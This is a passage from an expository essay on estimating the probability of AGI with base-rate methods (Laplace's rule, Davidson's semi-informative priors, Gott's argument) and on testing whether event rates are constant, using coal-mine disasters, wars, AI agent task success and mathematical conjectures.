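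### Starting from a lower first-trial probability

Davidson keeps the trials but replaces Laplace's uniform prior, which is a beta distribution, with another from the same family. Two numbers specify the new prior. The first is the first-trial probability, 1/N, and the second is the number of virtual successes, v, which sets how strongly the forecaster holds to that probability.

One can picture the prior as an imaginary record of v successes in vN trials. Its success rate is v/(vN), which is 1/N. After n real failures there are still v successes, now in vN + n trials, so

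predicted rate = v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. The Jeffreys prior is N = 2 and v = 0.5.

Davidson mostly uses one virtual success. The predicted rate is then 1/(N + n), and multiplying the chances of failure together, as with Laplace's rule, gives

P(no success in the next m trials) = (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

A forecaster with N = 300 therefore makes the same predictions as a follower of Laplace who has already seen 298 extra failures.

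This also keeps the length of a trial from affecting the result, provided the forecaster chooses N by thinking about a period of time. Suppose someone in 1956 gives AGI a 10% chance within 20 years. With one virtual success, that requires N = 181 for yearly trials and N = 2,161 for monthly trials. After 70 years of failure, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/260 with yearly trials and 120/3,120 with monthly trials, both of which are 3.8%.

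Davidson bases his preferred range for the first-trial probability, 1/1000 to 1/100 with a central value of 1/300, on his comparison cases. If trials are counted from 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated from 2020, is 1.5% at 1/1000, 4.2% at 1/300 and 8.9% at 1/100.

### The ten years after 2026

Moving the forecast to the end of 2026 makes n = 70 and m = 10. For N = 300, the chance of no AGI is 369/379, so the chance of AGI is 2.6%. For N = 100, the chance of no AGI is 169/179, so the chance of AGI is 5.6%. The table also includes results from the other methods. All the results count failures from 1956 and assume that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026.

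| Method | Chance of AGI in 2027 | Chance in the first ten years, as seen from 1956 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-invariant rule | 1/71 | No usable value | 12.5% |
| Laplace's rule, yearly trials | 1/72 | 91% | 12.3% |
| Jeffreys prior, yearly trials | 1/142 | 82% | 6.4% |
| Davidson, N = 100 | 1/170 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| Davidson, N = 300 | 1/370 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Davidson, N = 1000 | 1/1070 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

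Every row uses the same 70 failures, so the differences come entirely from the priors. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI in the next m years is m/(N + n + m − 1). Over ten years, that is 10/81 for Laplace's rule, 10/179 for N = 100 and 10/379 for N = 300. The real record adds 70 to each denominator, but in the last one N adds 300, more than four times as much.

Slightly lowering Laplace's optimistic first-trial probability would therefore change little. Starting from 1/10 instead of 1/2 still gives 11.2% by the end of 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/N, the estimate drops substantially only when N is at least comparable to the 70 years already observed.

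The failures have also lowered Davidson's estimates much less than Laplace's. For N = 300, the chance of AGI in the next ten years was 3.2% in 1956 and is still 2.6% after 70 failures. A forecaster who started with that estimate would have given 70 years of failure a probability of 81%, so the record is unsurprising. Davidson concludes that the failures so far are not strong evidence against AGI in the near future. In his model, anyone who in 2020 put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have done so mainly because they believed from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

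The chance has fallen from his 4.2% to 2.6% because ten years remain before the same deadline, instead of 16. The fraction was 16/379 in 2020 and is 10/379 at the end of 2026, so the chance has shrunk exactly in proportion to the time remaining. The fall does not indicate that recent failures were especially informative.

### Virtual successes and the start date

The number of virtual successes expresses how confident the forecaster is about the difficulty of AGI before any failures. With many virtual successes, the prior is concentrated around the first-trial probability, and failures hardly change it. With few, the forecaster thinks AGI may be either very easy or very hard, and a run of failures soon suggests that it is very hard. Davidson calculated the effect for several values, using a start date of 1956 and looking ahead from 2020:

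| Virtual successes | Predicted rate after 100 failures, starting from 1/100 | AGI by 2036, starting from 1/100 | AGI by 2036, starting from 1/300 | AGI by 2036, starting from 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/1100 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.93% |
| 0.5 | 1/300 | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1/200 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1/150 | 11% | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1/110 | 14% | 5.1% | 1.6% |

The bottom row approximates a known constant rate. If the yearly chance were definitely 1/100, the chance of AGI in 16 years would be 15%, no matter how many failures had come before.

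Davidson prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, on intuitive grounds. With 0.1 virtual successes, 50 failures would cut the predicted rate from 1/100 to 1/600 a year. He considers this drop far too large, because 50 failures in a row are not very surprising at a rate of 1/100. With ten virtual successes, 100 failures would only cut the rate from 1/100 to 1/110, although a run that long has just a 37% chance at 1/100. Sevilla and Erdil want a more rigorous treatment of this choice.

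Changing the number of virtual successes within Davidson's range moves his 2036 figures by at most 2.5 percentage points. The real effect may be smaller, because a forecaster who wants roughly even odds of AGI in the first century would also adjust the first-trial probability. It would need to be near 1/100 with one virtual success and nearer 1/50 with half of one, which gives an 8.9% or 8.0% chance of AGI by 2036, respectively. The number of virtual successes matters more for later dates. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2100 is 33% with one virtual success and 23% with half of one.

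The start date has a similarly uneven effect. Davidson's main alternative to 1956 is 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to that of a human brain first became affordable. If AGI was out of reach before then, failures in the 1960s reveal little about the chance of success today. Starting in 2000 raises his figure for 2036 from 8.9% to 12% when the first-trial probability is 1/100, and from 4.2% to 4.8% when it is 1/300. At 1/1000 it stays at 1.5%. Moving the date back to 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, lowers the 8.9% to 8.4%. (Much earlier dates make sense only if an ancient or medieval year counts as a small fraction of a trial.)

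Laplace's rule and the time-invariant rule are far more sensitive to the start date, because they depend almost entirely on the record. At the end of 2026, a start date of 2000 leaves 26 failures. The time-invariant rule then gives a 27.8% chance of AGI within ten years, up from 12.5%, and Laplace's rule gives 27.0%. With N = 300, the same change raises the estimate from 2.6% to 3.0%.

These comparisons use the same N for both dates, which is a little artificial. Someone who starts the count in 2000 because computers had become powerful enough presumably thinks that 2000 was more promising than 1956. That person has replaced a constant rate over the whole history of AI with a low rate before 2000 and a constant one afterwards.

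### Why the predicted rate falls

The predicted rate falls in these models because each failure shifts probability from the high candidate rates to the low ones, as in the earlier example of 2% and 0.2% a year. Under Laplace's prior, the probability that the yearly chance of AGI is above 5% starts at 95% and falls to 2.6% after 70 failures, because a rate that high would almost certainly have produced a success by then.

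Davidson's prior assigns much less probability to high rates. With N = 300 and one virtual success, the probability that the true rate is above 1% starts at about 5%, and 70 failures reduce it to about 2.5%. His predicted rate therefore falls only from 1/300 to 1/370.

The expected date of AGI still recedes surprisingly quickly. With one virtual success and n failed years, the probability of AGI reaches 50% after another N + n − 1 years. At N = 300, that date was 2255 for a forecaster in 1956, and it is 2395 for one at the end of 2026. Seventy years of failure have delayed the date by 140 years, because each failed year moves the starting point forward by a year and also adds a year to the remaining wait.

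The predicted rate cannot fall below the lowest rate that the forecaster thinks possible. For example, a forecaster who is sure that AGI has at least a 0.1% chance each year can never predict less than 0.1%. Ord points out that if the true rate is certain to be above some minimum, the remaining wait eventually stops growing.

Allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, by contrast, lowers the estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives impossibility a 10% chance in 1956, as Davidson does in his central case, and otherwise uses N = 300. After 70 failures, the probability that AGI is impossible has risen to about 12%, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 2.3% instead of 2.6%.

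### Gott's argument and the Lindy effect

The physicist Gott (1993) reached the time-invariant formula without mentioning trials or rates. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He assumed that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so he was equally likely to be seeing the wall at any point in its life. There was then a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life, in which case its remaining life would be between a third of its age and three times its age. Gott recalls telling a friend that there was a 50% chance the wall would stand for another two and two-thirds to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

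In general, the argument gives a probability of 1/(1 + t/T) that something of present age T will last at least a further time t. This is the time-invariant rule. Gott also gives a 95% range for the remaining time, from 1/39 to 39 times the present age. The period of AI research without AGI will have lasted 70 years at the end of 2026, so its range is 1.8 to 2,730 more years.

In Gott's formula, the even-odds point is always another T years away, which is one form of the Lindy effect. Ord shows that Laplace's rule has nearly the same property. After a long run of n failures, the run has an even chance of continuing for about n more, and the average further wait is infinite. Davidson's version keeps only the weaker property that the expected wait grows as the record gets longer. With N = 300 and 70 failures, the even-odds wait is 369 years, more than five times the length of the record. Ord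 also finds that the effect disappears if the true rate grows exponentially, in which case a long record of failure would not imply a longer wait.

The most serious objection to Gott's argument is that it need not hold once a thing's age is known. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) accepts that about half the things in a sample picked without regard to age will be in the first half of their lives, but it does not follow that any particular one has an even chance of doubling its age. Caves asked colleagues about their dogs and found six over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves confirmed in 2008 that he would have won all six.

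Gott defends the formula by citing its past accuracy. Of the 313 world leaders in power on a single day in 1993, 94.55% stayed in office for a time within his 95% range, with one case still undecided. But those leaders were picked without regard to how long each had served, and Caves agrees that the formula works for such samples. AGI, by contrast, is a single case, and the forecaster knows how long the record of failures is.

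For a single case of known age, Caves shows that Gott's formula holds only under one prior, in which the probability density of a total duration T is proportional to 1/T². This prior has no typical time scale. A flat prior over the rate produces the same density, so the time-invariant rule makes the same assumption about AGI. Caves considers the formula the best choice when nobody can identify a relevant time scale, and inappropriate otherwise.

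The successful research efforts on Davidson's list took a median of 75 years, which gives at least a rough time scale for AGI. Caves recommends trying to build such information into the prior, even when it is difficult, and Davidson does so when he chooses N. His version is therefore the better starting point for AGI, although its accuracy depends on N, which different forecasters could reasonably set at 100 or 1,000.

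## Testing whether a rate is constant

Every estimate so far assumes that the true rate was the same in 1956 as in 2026. When a process has produced many events, a statistician can test that assumption using their dates. There are no such events for AGI, but mining accidents, wars and mathematical proofs give some idea of how many the test needs.

### Looking for a change point: British coal mines

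The simplest check is to split a record in two and compare the counts. *Gibbs sampler* (Lopes, 2014) lists the number of coal-mining disasters in Great Britain for each year from 1851 to 1962. There were 191 in total. Each killed ten or more people, according to *coal*, the documentation for a copy of the data. At a constant rate, about 68 would have happened in the first 40 years, but 125 did. The average was 3.1 a year through 1890 and 0.9 a year afterwards, a difference far too large to be chance.

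This comparison uses a date picked after looking at the counts. In *Asymptotic Inference for a Change-Point Poisson Process*, Akman and Raftery (1986) instead estimate the date together with the rates, using a model in which the rate has one value up to a change point and another after it. Lopes uses a model of this kind and dates the change to 1890, with a 95% interval from 1886 to 1895.

It is harder to tell whether a rate changed than to date a change. Even if the rate is constant, someone who tries every possible date will find one that splits the record rather well, so the best split has to provide stronger evidence than the usual significance tables require. Loader (1992), in *A Log-Linear Model for a Poisson Process Change Point*, points out that standard large-sample theory is not valid for this test and derives approximate significance levels to replace it. The evidence of a change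 in the coal-mining data easily meets this stricter standard, but it is hard to tell by eye whether the rate fell abruptly, and Loader also considers models in which it changes gradually. Lancaster University's *Yearly Coal Mining Disasters* (2022) fits three change points instead of one, at 1892, 1930 and 1948. The yearly average was 0.8 disasters from 1892 to 1930, 1.5 from 1930 to 1948, and 0.3 after that.

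The cause is also uncertain. A new law on mine safety took effect in January 1888, output per miner fell sharply at the end of the 1880s, and the miners formed a national union in late 1889. All three fall within the 95% interval, so the dates of the disasters cannot show which of these changes mattered.

A forecaster at the end of 1890 had 40 years of data covering 125 disasters, far more than anyone will have for AGI. Projecting that rate forward to 1962 would have given about 225 more disasters, but there were 66.

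### Comparing waiting times with a curve: wars

A second test uses the gaps between events. With a constant rate r, the share of gaps longer than t is exp(−r × t), so a plot of the logarithm of that share against t is a straight line. If the rate varies a lot, the record has more very short and very long gaps than a constant rate would produce, and the line bends.

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested whether wars between states have become rarer or smaller since 1945. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) presents the analysis again. His data cover 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003, on average 1.91 years apart. He fitted a constant-rate curve to the gaps between wars, simulated many records from that curve, and measured how far each one differed from it. About 13% of the simulated records differed at least as much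 as the real one, so by the usual 5% standard the gaps are compatible with a constant rate.

Clauset then looked at large wars, which he defined as the deadliest quarter (at least 26,625 battle deaths). There were 19 between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Many scholars call the second period the long peace. To see whether the long peace needs an explanation, he kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. In 62% of these simulated histories, there was a period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars.

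That test allows the quiet period to fall anywhere, which makes a constant rate harder to reject. But choosing 1940 in advance as the start of the quiet period would not change the result. If 24 large wars fall at random over 181 years, five or fewer land in the last 64 years about 10% of the time.

Clauset also calculated how long the long peace must last to count as a statistically significant change in the rate. If large wars keep arriving once every 12.8 years, it must last about 100 years from 2003. With no large wars at all, it would reach significance only a few decades sooner. The rate of large wars may therefore have halved in the 1940s, but no one could demonstrate this from the counts until about 2100. Clauset says he can rule out only a dramatic change, partly because his sample is small.

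Other researchers have found a change in the same kind of data. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the full distribution of battle deaths rather than concentrating on the largest wars, as earlier work had, and found that 1950 was the most likely change point. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) reports changes around 1910 and 1950, and also around the 1830s and 1994. These results concern the size of wars, so they don't contradict a constant rate of new ones. The unit of measurement also matters, since one team that tested 1950 found a shift only when it divided battle deaths by world population, according to the *Hemoclysm Working Paper*. Clauset warns against dividing by world population because it has grown so much that almost any count per head will appear to fall.

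A total can also stay steady because changes in its parts cancel out. Clauset suggests that wars may have become rarer among European powers and more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. He calls the apparent stability "a profound mystery", given how much else has changed since 1823.

### The Weibull model, and AI agents that fail partway through a task

The exponential curve has one adjustable number, the rate. The Weibull model adds a second, which lets the rate rise or fall steadily as time passes:

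S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

r(t) = (k/s) × (t/s)^(k − 1)

Here s sets the time scale, and k, the shape parameter, determines whether the rate rises, falls or stays constant. If k = 1, the power in the second formula is zero and the rate is 1/s at all times. If k is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a machine that wears out; with k = 2, it doubles whenever t doubles. If k is below 1, the rate falls; with k = 0.6, each doubling of t multiplies it by 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76. To test whether the rate is constant, a statistician estimates k from the data and checks whether 1 lies outside the estimate's margin of error.

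This test recently overturned a constant-rate model of AI systems. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) examined results that the research organisation METR had collected on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. METR measured the length of each task by how long a person takes to do it. Ord proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, because it has to get through two one-hour stretches.

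The model makes a prediction that one can check. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For the best agent METR had then tested, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. People fitted less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant rate predicts only 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that figure halves the success rate with each doubling of the time, instead of with each further hour and a half.)

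In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted the Weibull model to METR's data. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that k was below 1 for every AI system, by a statistically significant margin, and clustered around 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. The agreement across all the AI systems persuaded Ord that his constant rate was probably wrong. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because an extra parameter always improves the fit.

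If k = 0.6, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks has a 35% chance of completing a two-hour task, compared with 25% at a constant rate. Its chance of completing a six-minute task is 84% instead of 93%. The constant-rate model underestimated success on long tasks and overestimated it on short ones.

Even so, Hamilton's result doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. In a footnote to his 2025 paper, Ord pointed out that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. The pooled failure rate would then fall because the harder tasks tend to fail first, even if the rate were constant within every task. A Weibull fit to the pooled results gives k below 1 whether agents become more reliable or the tasks just differ in difficulty. METR's log-logistic curve also fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that the two curves' estimates of the task length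 at which success drops below 99% differ by a factor of 20.

This failure rate is different from the rate at which AGI arrives. It measures how likely an agent is to fail a task per minute of human work within that task. Whether an agent is less likely to fail in its third hour than in its first has no direct bearing on whether AGI is more likely in 2030 than in 2027.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

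Mathematical conjectures, one of Davidson's comparison cases, are closer to AGI because people are trying to solve them. Many are still unsolved, so averaging the time to solution over only the solved ones would give too short a time. The Kaplan–Meier method, which is standard in medical trials, corrects for this. For each age, one calculates what share of the conjectures still open at that age were solved then. Multiplying together the shares that stayed open gives the survival curve, which is the estimated share of conjectures still open at each age. An unsolved conjecture counts up to its present age and then drops out.

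In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal describes how AI Impacts applied this method to conjectures it found on Wikipedia in 2014 and rechecked in 2020. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely. That half-life corresponds to the yearly chance of about 1/170, or 0.6%, in Davidson's comparison.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used 144 conjectures from Wikipedia's list, of which mathematicians had resolved 60. They could not reject a constant rate of 1% a year, but three other families of curves fit about as well, with no significant difference, so the data also allow a rate that changes with age. They add that waiting times could look exponential even if the true pattern were different, because the number of new conjectures in their data triples about every 55 years.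 Few conjectures are therefore old enough to have waited for centuries, which makes long waits rare in the list whatever the true pattern. The Kaplan–Meier method largely avoids that distortion, but it cannot supply missing data, and Bergal warns that there are few points at the long end of the curve. Wikipedia's list probably also leaves out many conjectures that mathematicians solved quickly, as well as old, forgotten conjectures that remain unsolved.

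Even a perfect fit would not prove that the rate is constant. These curves show how the rate depends on a conjecture's age, not on the calendar year, and two opposite trends could be cancelling out. Mathematicians resolve the easier conjectures first, which lowers the average rate among the old ones, but the number of mathematicians grows, which raises it.

It is easy to misapply a constant rate, as Hisano and Sornette did in their own forecast. They gave a 41% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem, a famous question in computer science, by 2024. A 1% annual rate gives that chance over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was first stated. But by 2012, 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. Under a constant rate, those years don't affect the chance of a later solution, so the forecast for the remaining 12 years should have been about 11%. The problem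 was still open at the end of 2024.

### Whether AI systems have changed that rate

AI systems began to solve open mathematical problems while these curves were still the best available estimate. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. Nine mathematicians checked the result, according to The Indian Express' *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics*. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, records that in July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said he had found it using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

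Solving two famous conjectures in about two months is striking, but judging whether the rate has changed requires a fixed list of problems and a count of those solved. The Manifold prediction market question *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* provides a list of the 129 problems that Wikipedia's page of conjectures marked as open on 1 August 2025. At 0.6% to 1% a year, mathematicians and machines together would solve about 0.8 to 1.3 of them a year, or 0.9 to 1.5 by the end of September 2026. Rejecting a constant rate at the 5% level over those 14 months would take four accepted solutions at the lower rate and five at the higher one, so a doubling of the rate could easily go unnoticed for years.

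Smaller problems provide more events. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems Erdős posed. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 of them moved from "open" to "solved" in the 20 months to August 2025, mostly before AI systems could contribute much. That is 67 a year from a pool of perhaps 700, or nearly 10% a year, although some were older solutions that people had only just noticed.

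How impressive the AI results look depends on the choice of baseline. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. A set that size would yield about two solutions a year at the rate for famous conjectures, so nine in one project looks like a sharp increase. But the website's own earlier rate implies about 35 a year. Nine is still remarkable for a single automated system, but it does not by itself show that problems are being solved faster than before.

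Several of the claimed solutions also turned out not to be new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed in a since-deleted post that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but Bloom explained that the system had only found existing literature. On Christmas Day 2025 two enthusiasts announced that a language model had solved Problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. A separate Google DeepMind team went through 700 problems marked as open and reported four new solutions and nine forgotten ones. These rediscoveries are useful, but counting them as proofs from 2025 or 2026 would inflate the rate.

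Unread proofs also make it harder to decide what counts as an event. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post 100- to 200-page papers that an AI system wrote and checked but no human has read. Some proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and those deserve more trust, provided that the formal statement matches the original problem. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes a "proposed solution" that OpenAI's agents reached in 88 hours, and the controversy that followed. That solution shouldn't count as an event until mathematicians accept it.

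Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", and they designed their benchmark to address this. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty, and five AI systems attempted all of them with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four solved none. The set contains only problems that remained unsolved after months of earlier attempts with AI, so the score probably understates how much AI has raised the solution rate for Erdős problems as a whole.

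AI probably raised the rate in 2026 for some problems in number theory and combinatorics, but nobody has measured by how much. Part of the effect is that AI is replacing mathematicians' work on these problems. Noga Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because AI can now solve them. There is less evidence that the rate has risen for famous conjectures in general, and Asia Times reported in July 2026 that people still produced most new mathematical results in any given month. If the rate has changed, the 117-year half-life will be a poor guide to the next decade, as the mining record of 1890 was for the decades after it.

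### What a record with no events can rule out

None of these tests works for AGI, because each of them compares events with one another. A record without events still limits what the rate can have been. If R is the accumulated rate, meaning the yearly rates added up since 1956, then the chance of no AGI so far is exp(−R). To exclude a hypothesis at the 95% level is to reject it if the actual record would have had less than a 5% chance under it. That happens when

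exp(−R) < 0.05, or R > ln(20) ≈ 3.0

So the record excludes any history in which the yearly rates add up to more than about 3.0. If the rate was a constant r for the 70 years to the end of 2026, the sum R is 70 × r, so r can be at most 3.0/70, or about 4.3% a year.

Suppose instead that the rate grew by 10% a year, compounding continuously, and has now reached r. Going back t years, it was r × exp(−0.1 × t). Adding this up over 70 years gives

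R = r × (1 − exp(−7))/0.1 ≈ 10 × r

With R limited to 3.0, r can now be as high as 30% a year, or 27% if the growth compounds once a year. The last ten years account for 63% of the total, and the years before 1976 account for less than 1%. The table applies the same limit to other histories.

| History of the rate from 1956 to the end of 2026 | Highest rate at the end of 2026 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at that rate, if the pattern continues |
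|---|---|---|
| Falling by 10% a year | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 35% |
| Growing by 5% a year | 15% | 87% |
| Growing by 10% a year | 30% | 99% |
| Zero until the end of 2016, constant since | 30% | 95% |

The upper limit on today's rate varies a thousandfold with the assumed history, and the record fits every row equally well. The argument that 70 years of failure rule out a high chance of AGI next year therefore depends on assuming a constant rate, or something close to it. Similarly, if the rate has followed a Weibull curve since 1956, its present value is k × R/70, so its upper limit is k times 4.3%, and k cannot be estimated without any events.

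These figures are ceilings on the rate, not estimates of it, and they provide no floor because a rate of zero fits a record of failures best. The probability that the rate is below a ceiling depends on the prior, so it need not be 95%. With a flat prior over a constant rate, as in Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule, the 95% point after 70 years does come out at 4.3%, but with Davidson's N = 300 it is about 0.8%.

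The record is also not evidence for one history over another if their totals are equal. A constant rate of 0.7% a year and a rate that has grown by 10% a year to reach 5% both give R = 0.5, and so a 61% chance of 70 years without AGI. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who thought the two equally likely in 1956 should still think so at the end of 2026. But over the following ten years the first gives a 7% chance of AGI and the second gives 58%. Any reason to prefer one has to come from evidence about what drives the rate, although another decade without AGI would help a little. Its probability is 93% under the constant rate and 42% under the growing one, so it would shift the odds towards the constant rate by a factor of 2.2.

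## Letting the rate follow research effort and computing power

A constant yearly rate gives an ancient year the same weight as a modern one, so counting calendar years produces strange results when the start date is very early. At one trial a year, moving the start date from 1956 to 5000 BC adds almost 7,000 failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this lowers Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, from 4.2% to 0.22%. Raising the first-trial probability to 1/50 with the early start date increases the estimate only to 0.23%.

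Davidson fixes this by counting an ancient year as a small fraction of a trial. He tries three ways of weighting each year: by world population, by the percentage growth of the world economy, and by the percentage growth of French output per person, his stand-in for technological progress in the leading countries. He scales each set of weights so that the years from 1956 to 2020 average one trial each. The years from 5000 BC to 1956 then amount to 168 trials by population, 220 by economic growth and 139 by technological progress.

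With 139 ancient trials and 64 modern ones, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(300 + 203 + 16 − 1), or 3.1%. Weighting by population gives 2.9%, and weighting by economic growth gives 2.7%. The French figures probably understate ancient progress, which often increased population instead of incomes, but doubling the 139 ancient trials would lower the 3.1% estimate only to 2.4%. A forecaster who takes very early start dates seriously should therefore lower the estimate based on a 1956 start by about a third.

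With these weights, the constant is no longer the chance per year. It is the chance per unit of progress, and the yearly rate is

r(t) = p × k(t)

where p is the chance of success per trial and k(t) is the number of trials in year t. The forecaster still lowers the estimate of p after failures, exactly as before. But population and economic growth say little about how the rate has changed since 1956. For that, a forecaster needs a measure of the effort that goes into AI itself.

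### Counting researchers

One of Davidson's alternatives defines a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years, meaning all the years of work AI researchers have done so far. A trial therefore takes 10 more researcher-years when the total is 1,000, and 1,000 more when the total is 100,000.

He bases this definition on a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

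Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ controls how past progress affects present research. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive; if it is below zero, new ideas become harder to find. Jones argued that φ is less than 1, because if it were exactly 1, technology's percentage growth rate would rise with the number of researchers. In the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially, but the growth rate stayed roughly the same.

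Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives

A^(1 − φ)/(1 − φ) = δ × R, so A = c × R^m

where R is total researcher-years, c is a constant and m = 1/(1 − φ). If φ is 0.5, then m is 2, and every 1% increase in R raises A by 2.01%. Other values of φ give other percentages, but for any given φ the percentage is the same each time. Davidson then adds an assumption of his own, that each 1% rise in A has the same chance of producing AGI. His reason is that impressive breakthroughs do not seem to become more frequent with each successive 1%. That is an impression, and the definition depends on it.

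Giving every researcher-year the same chance of producing AGI has two problems. First, with one virtual success, the cumulative probability of AGI would go from 25% to 75% while total effort grew ninefold, which takes 21 years in a field growing by 11% a year. Someone who has little idea how hard AGI is should not put half of their probability on a particular 21-year period. Second, each year adds about a tenth of all the effort to date, so the predicted chance of success in the next year would settle at about 10% and stay there, even after a thousand years of failure.

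Percentage trials avoid both problems, but they make the yearly rate depend on how fast the field is growing, not on how large it is. A field that grows by 11% a year completes about 10.5 trials every year, whether it has a hundred researchers or a million. Steady exponential growth therefore makes the yearly rate constant again.

To choose a first-trial probability for the new trials, Davidson assumes that the calendar estimate is right for a field that grows at an ordinary speed. He takes ordinary growth to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses 11%, the growth in peer-reviewed papers over the two decades before 2019. At that speed AI completes about 2.5 times as many trials a year as an ordinary field, so the 64 years of failure count as 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. The chance of AGI by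 2036 is then 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, twice the calendar estimate.

Both growth rates are uncertain. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, which would raise the estimate to 11%. One count of AI publications grew by only 3% a year over about a decade, which would lower it to 3.2%. If an ordinary field grows by 8.6% a year, the estimate is 5.1%. If the forecast starts at the end of 2026 and AI research has kept growing by 11% a year, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 5.0%, compared with 2.6% when counting calendar years.

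### Counting computing power

The other alternative is a 1% increase in the computing power used in the largest training run so far. A training run is the process that produces an AI model, and researchers measure its size in arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 operations and cost about $4.6 million.

Davidson uses an OpenAI study of image recognition to compare computing with research. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings. Total researcher-years doubled roughly once in that time. He therefore treats five doublings of the computing used in the largest run as equivalent to one doubling of researcher-years.

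He starts the count with one dollar's worth of computing in 1956. From there to GPT-3, the computing used in the largest run grew by a factor of about 5 × 10^17, or 59 doublings. He treats these as equivalent to about 12 doublings of researcher-years, which would take an ordinary field 193 years. On this measure, AI had had three times as many failed chances by 2020 as a count of calendar years would give. Even so, growth to 2036 adds enough new chances to raise the estimate. The estimated chance of AGI by then is 7% if developers spend $100 million on the largest run, and 13% if they spend $100 billion. Both scenarios assume that computing becomes a hundred times cheaper.

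The average of the two, based on computing growth alone, is about 10%. Comparisons with biology raise Davidson's central estimate to 15%. In one, he assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run matches the computation in a human brain over 30 years, about 10^24 operations. In another, the chance reaches even only when a run matches all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41. He combines the evolutionary figure with a minimum of 10^21 operations, enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks while fixing its faults. Developers passed that minimum only shortly before GPT-3, so it acts as a very late start date and removes nearly all the failures. He calls these comparisons highly speculative, and they deserve less weight than the count of computing growth.

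### Growth since 2020

The computing power used in training runs has grown much faster than his scenarios assumed. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. The largest run it lists is for Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025. That run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 1,667 times as many as GPT-3. Growth of that size equals ln(1,667)/ln(1.01), or 746, successive increases of 1%.

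| | Size of largest run at the end | 1% increases since GPT-3 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious scenario, $100 million by 2036 | 6.5 × 10^26 | 772 | 48 |
| Middle scenario, $1 billion by 2036 | 6.5 × 10^27 | 1,004 | 63 |
| Aggressive scenario, $100 billion by 2036 | 6.5 × 10^29 | 1,466 | 92 |
| Actual growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 746 | 149 |

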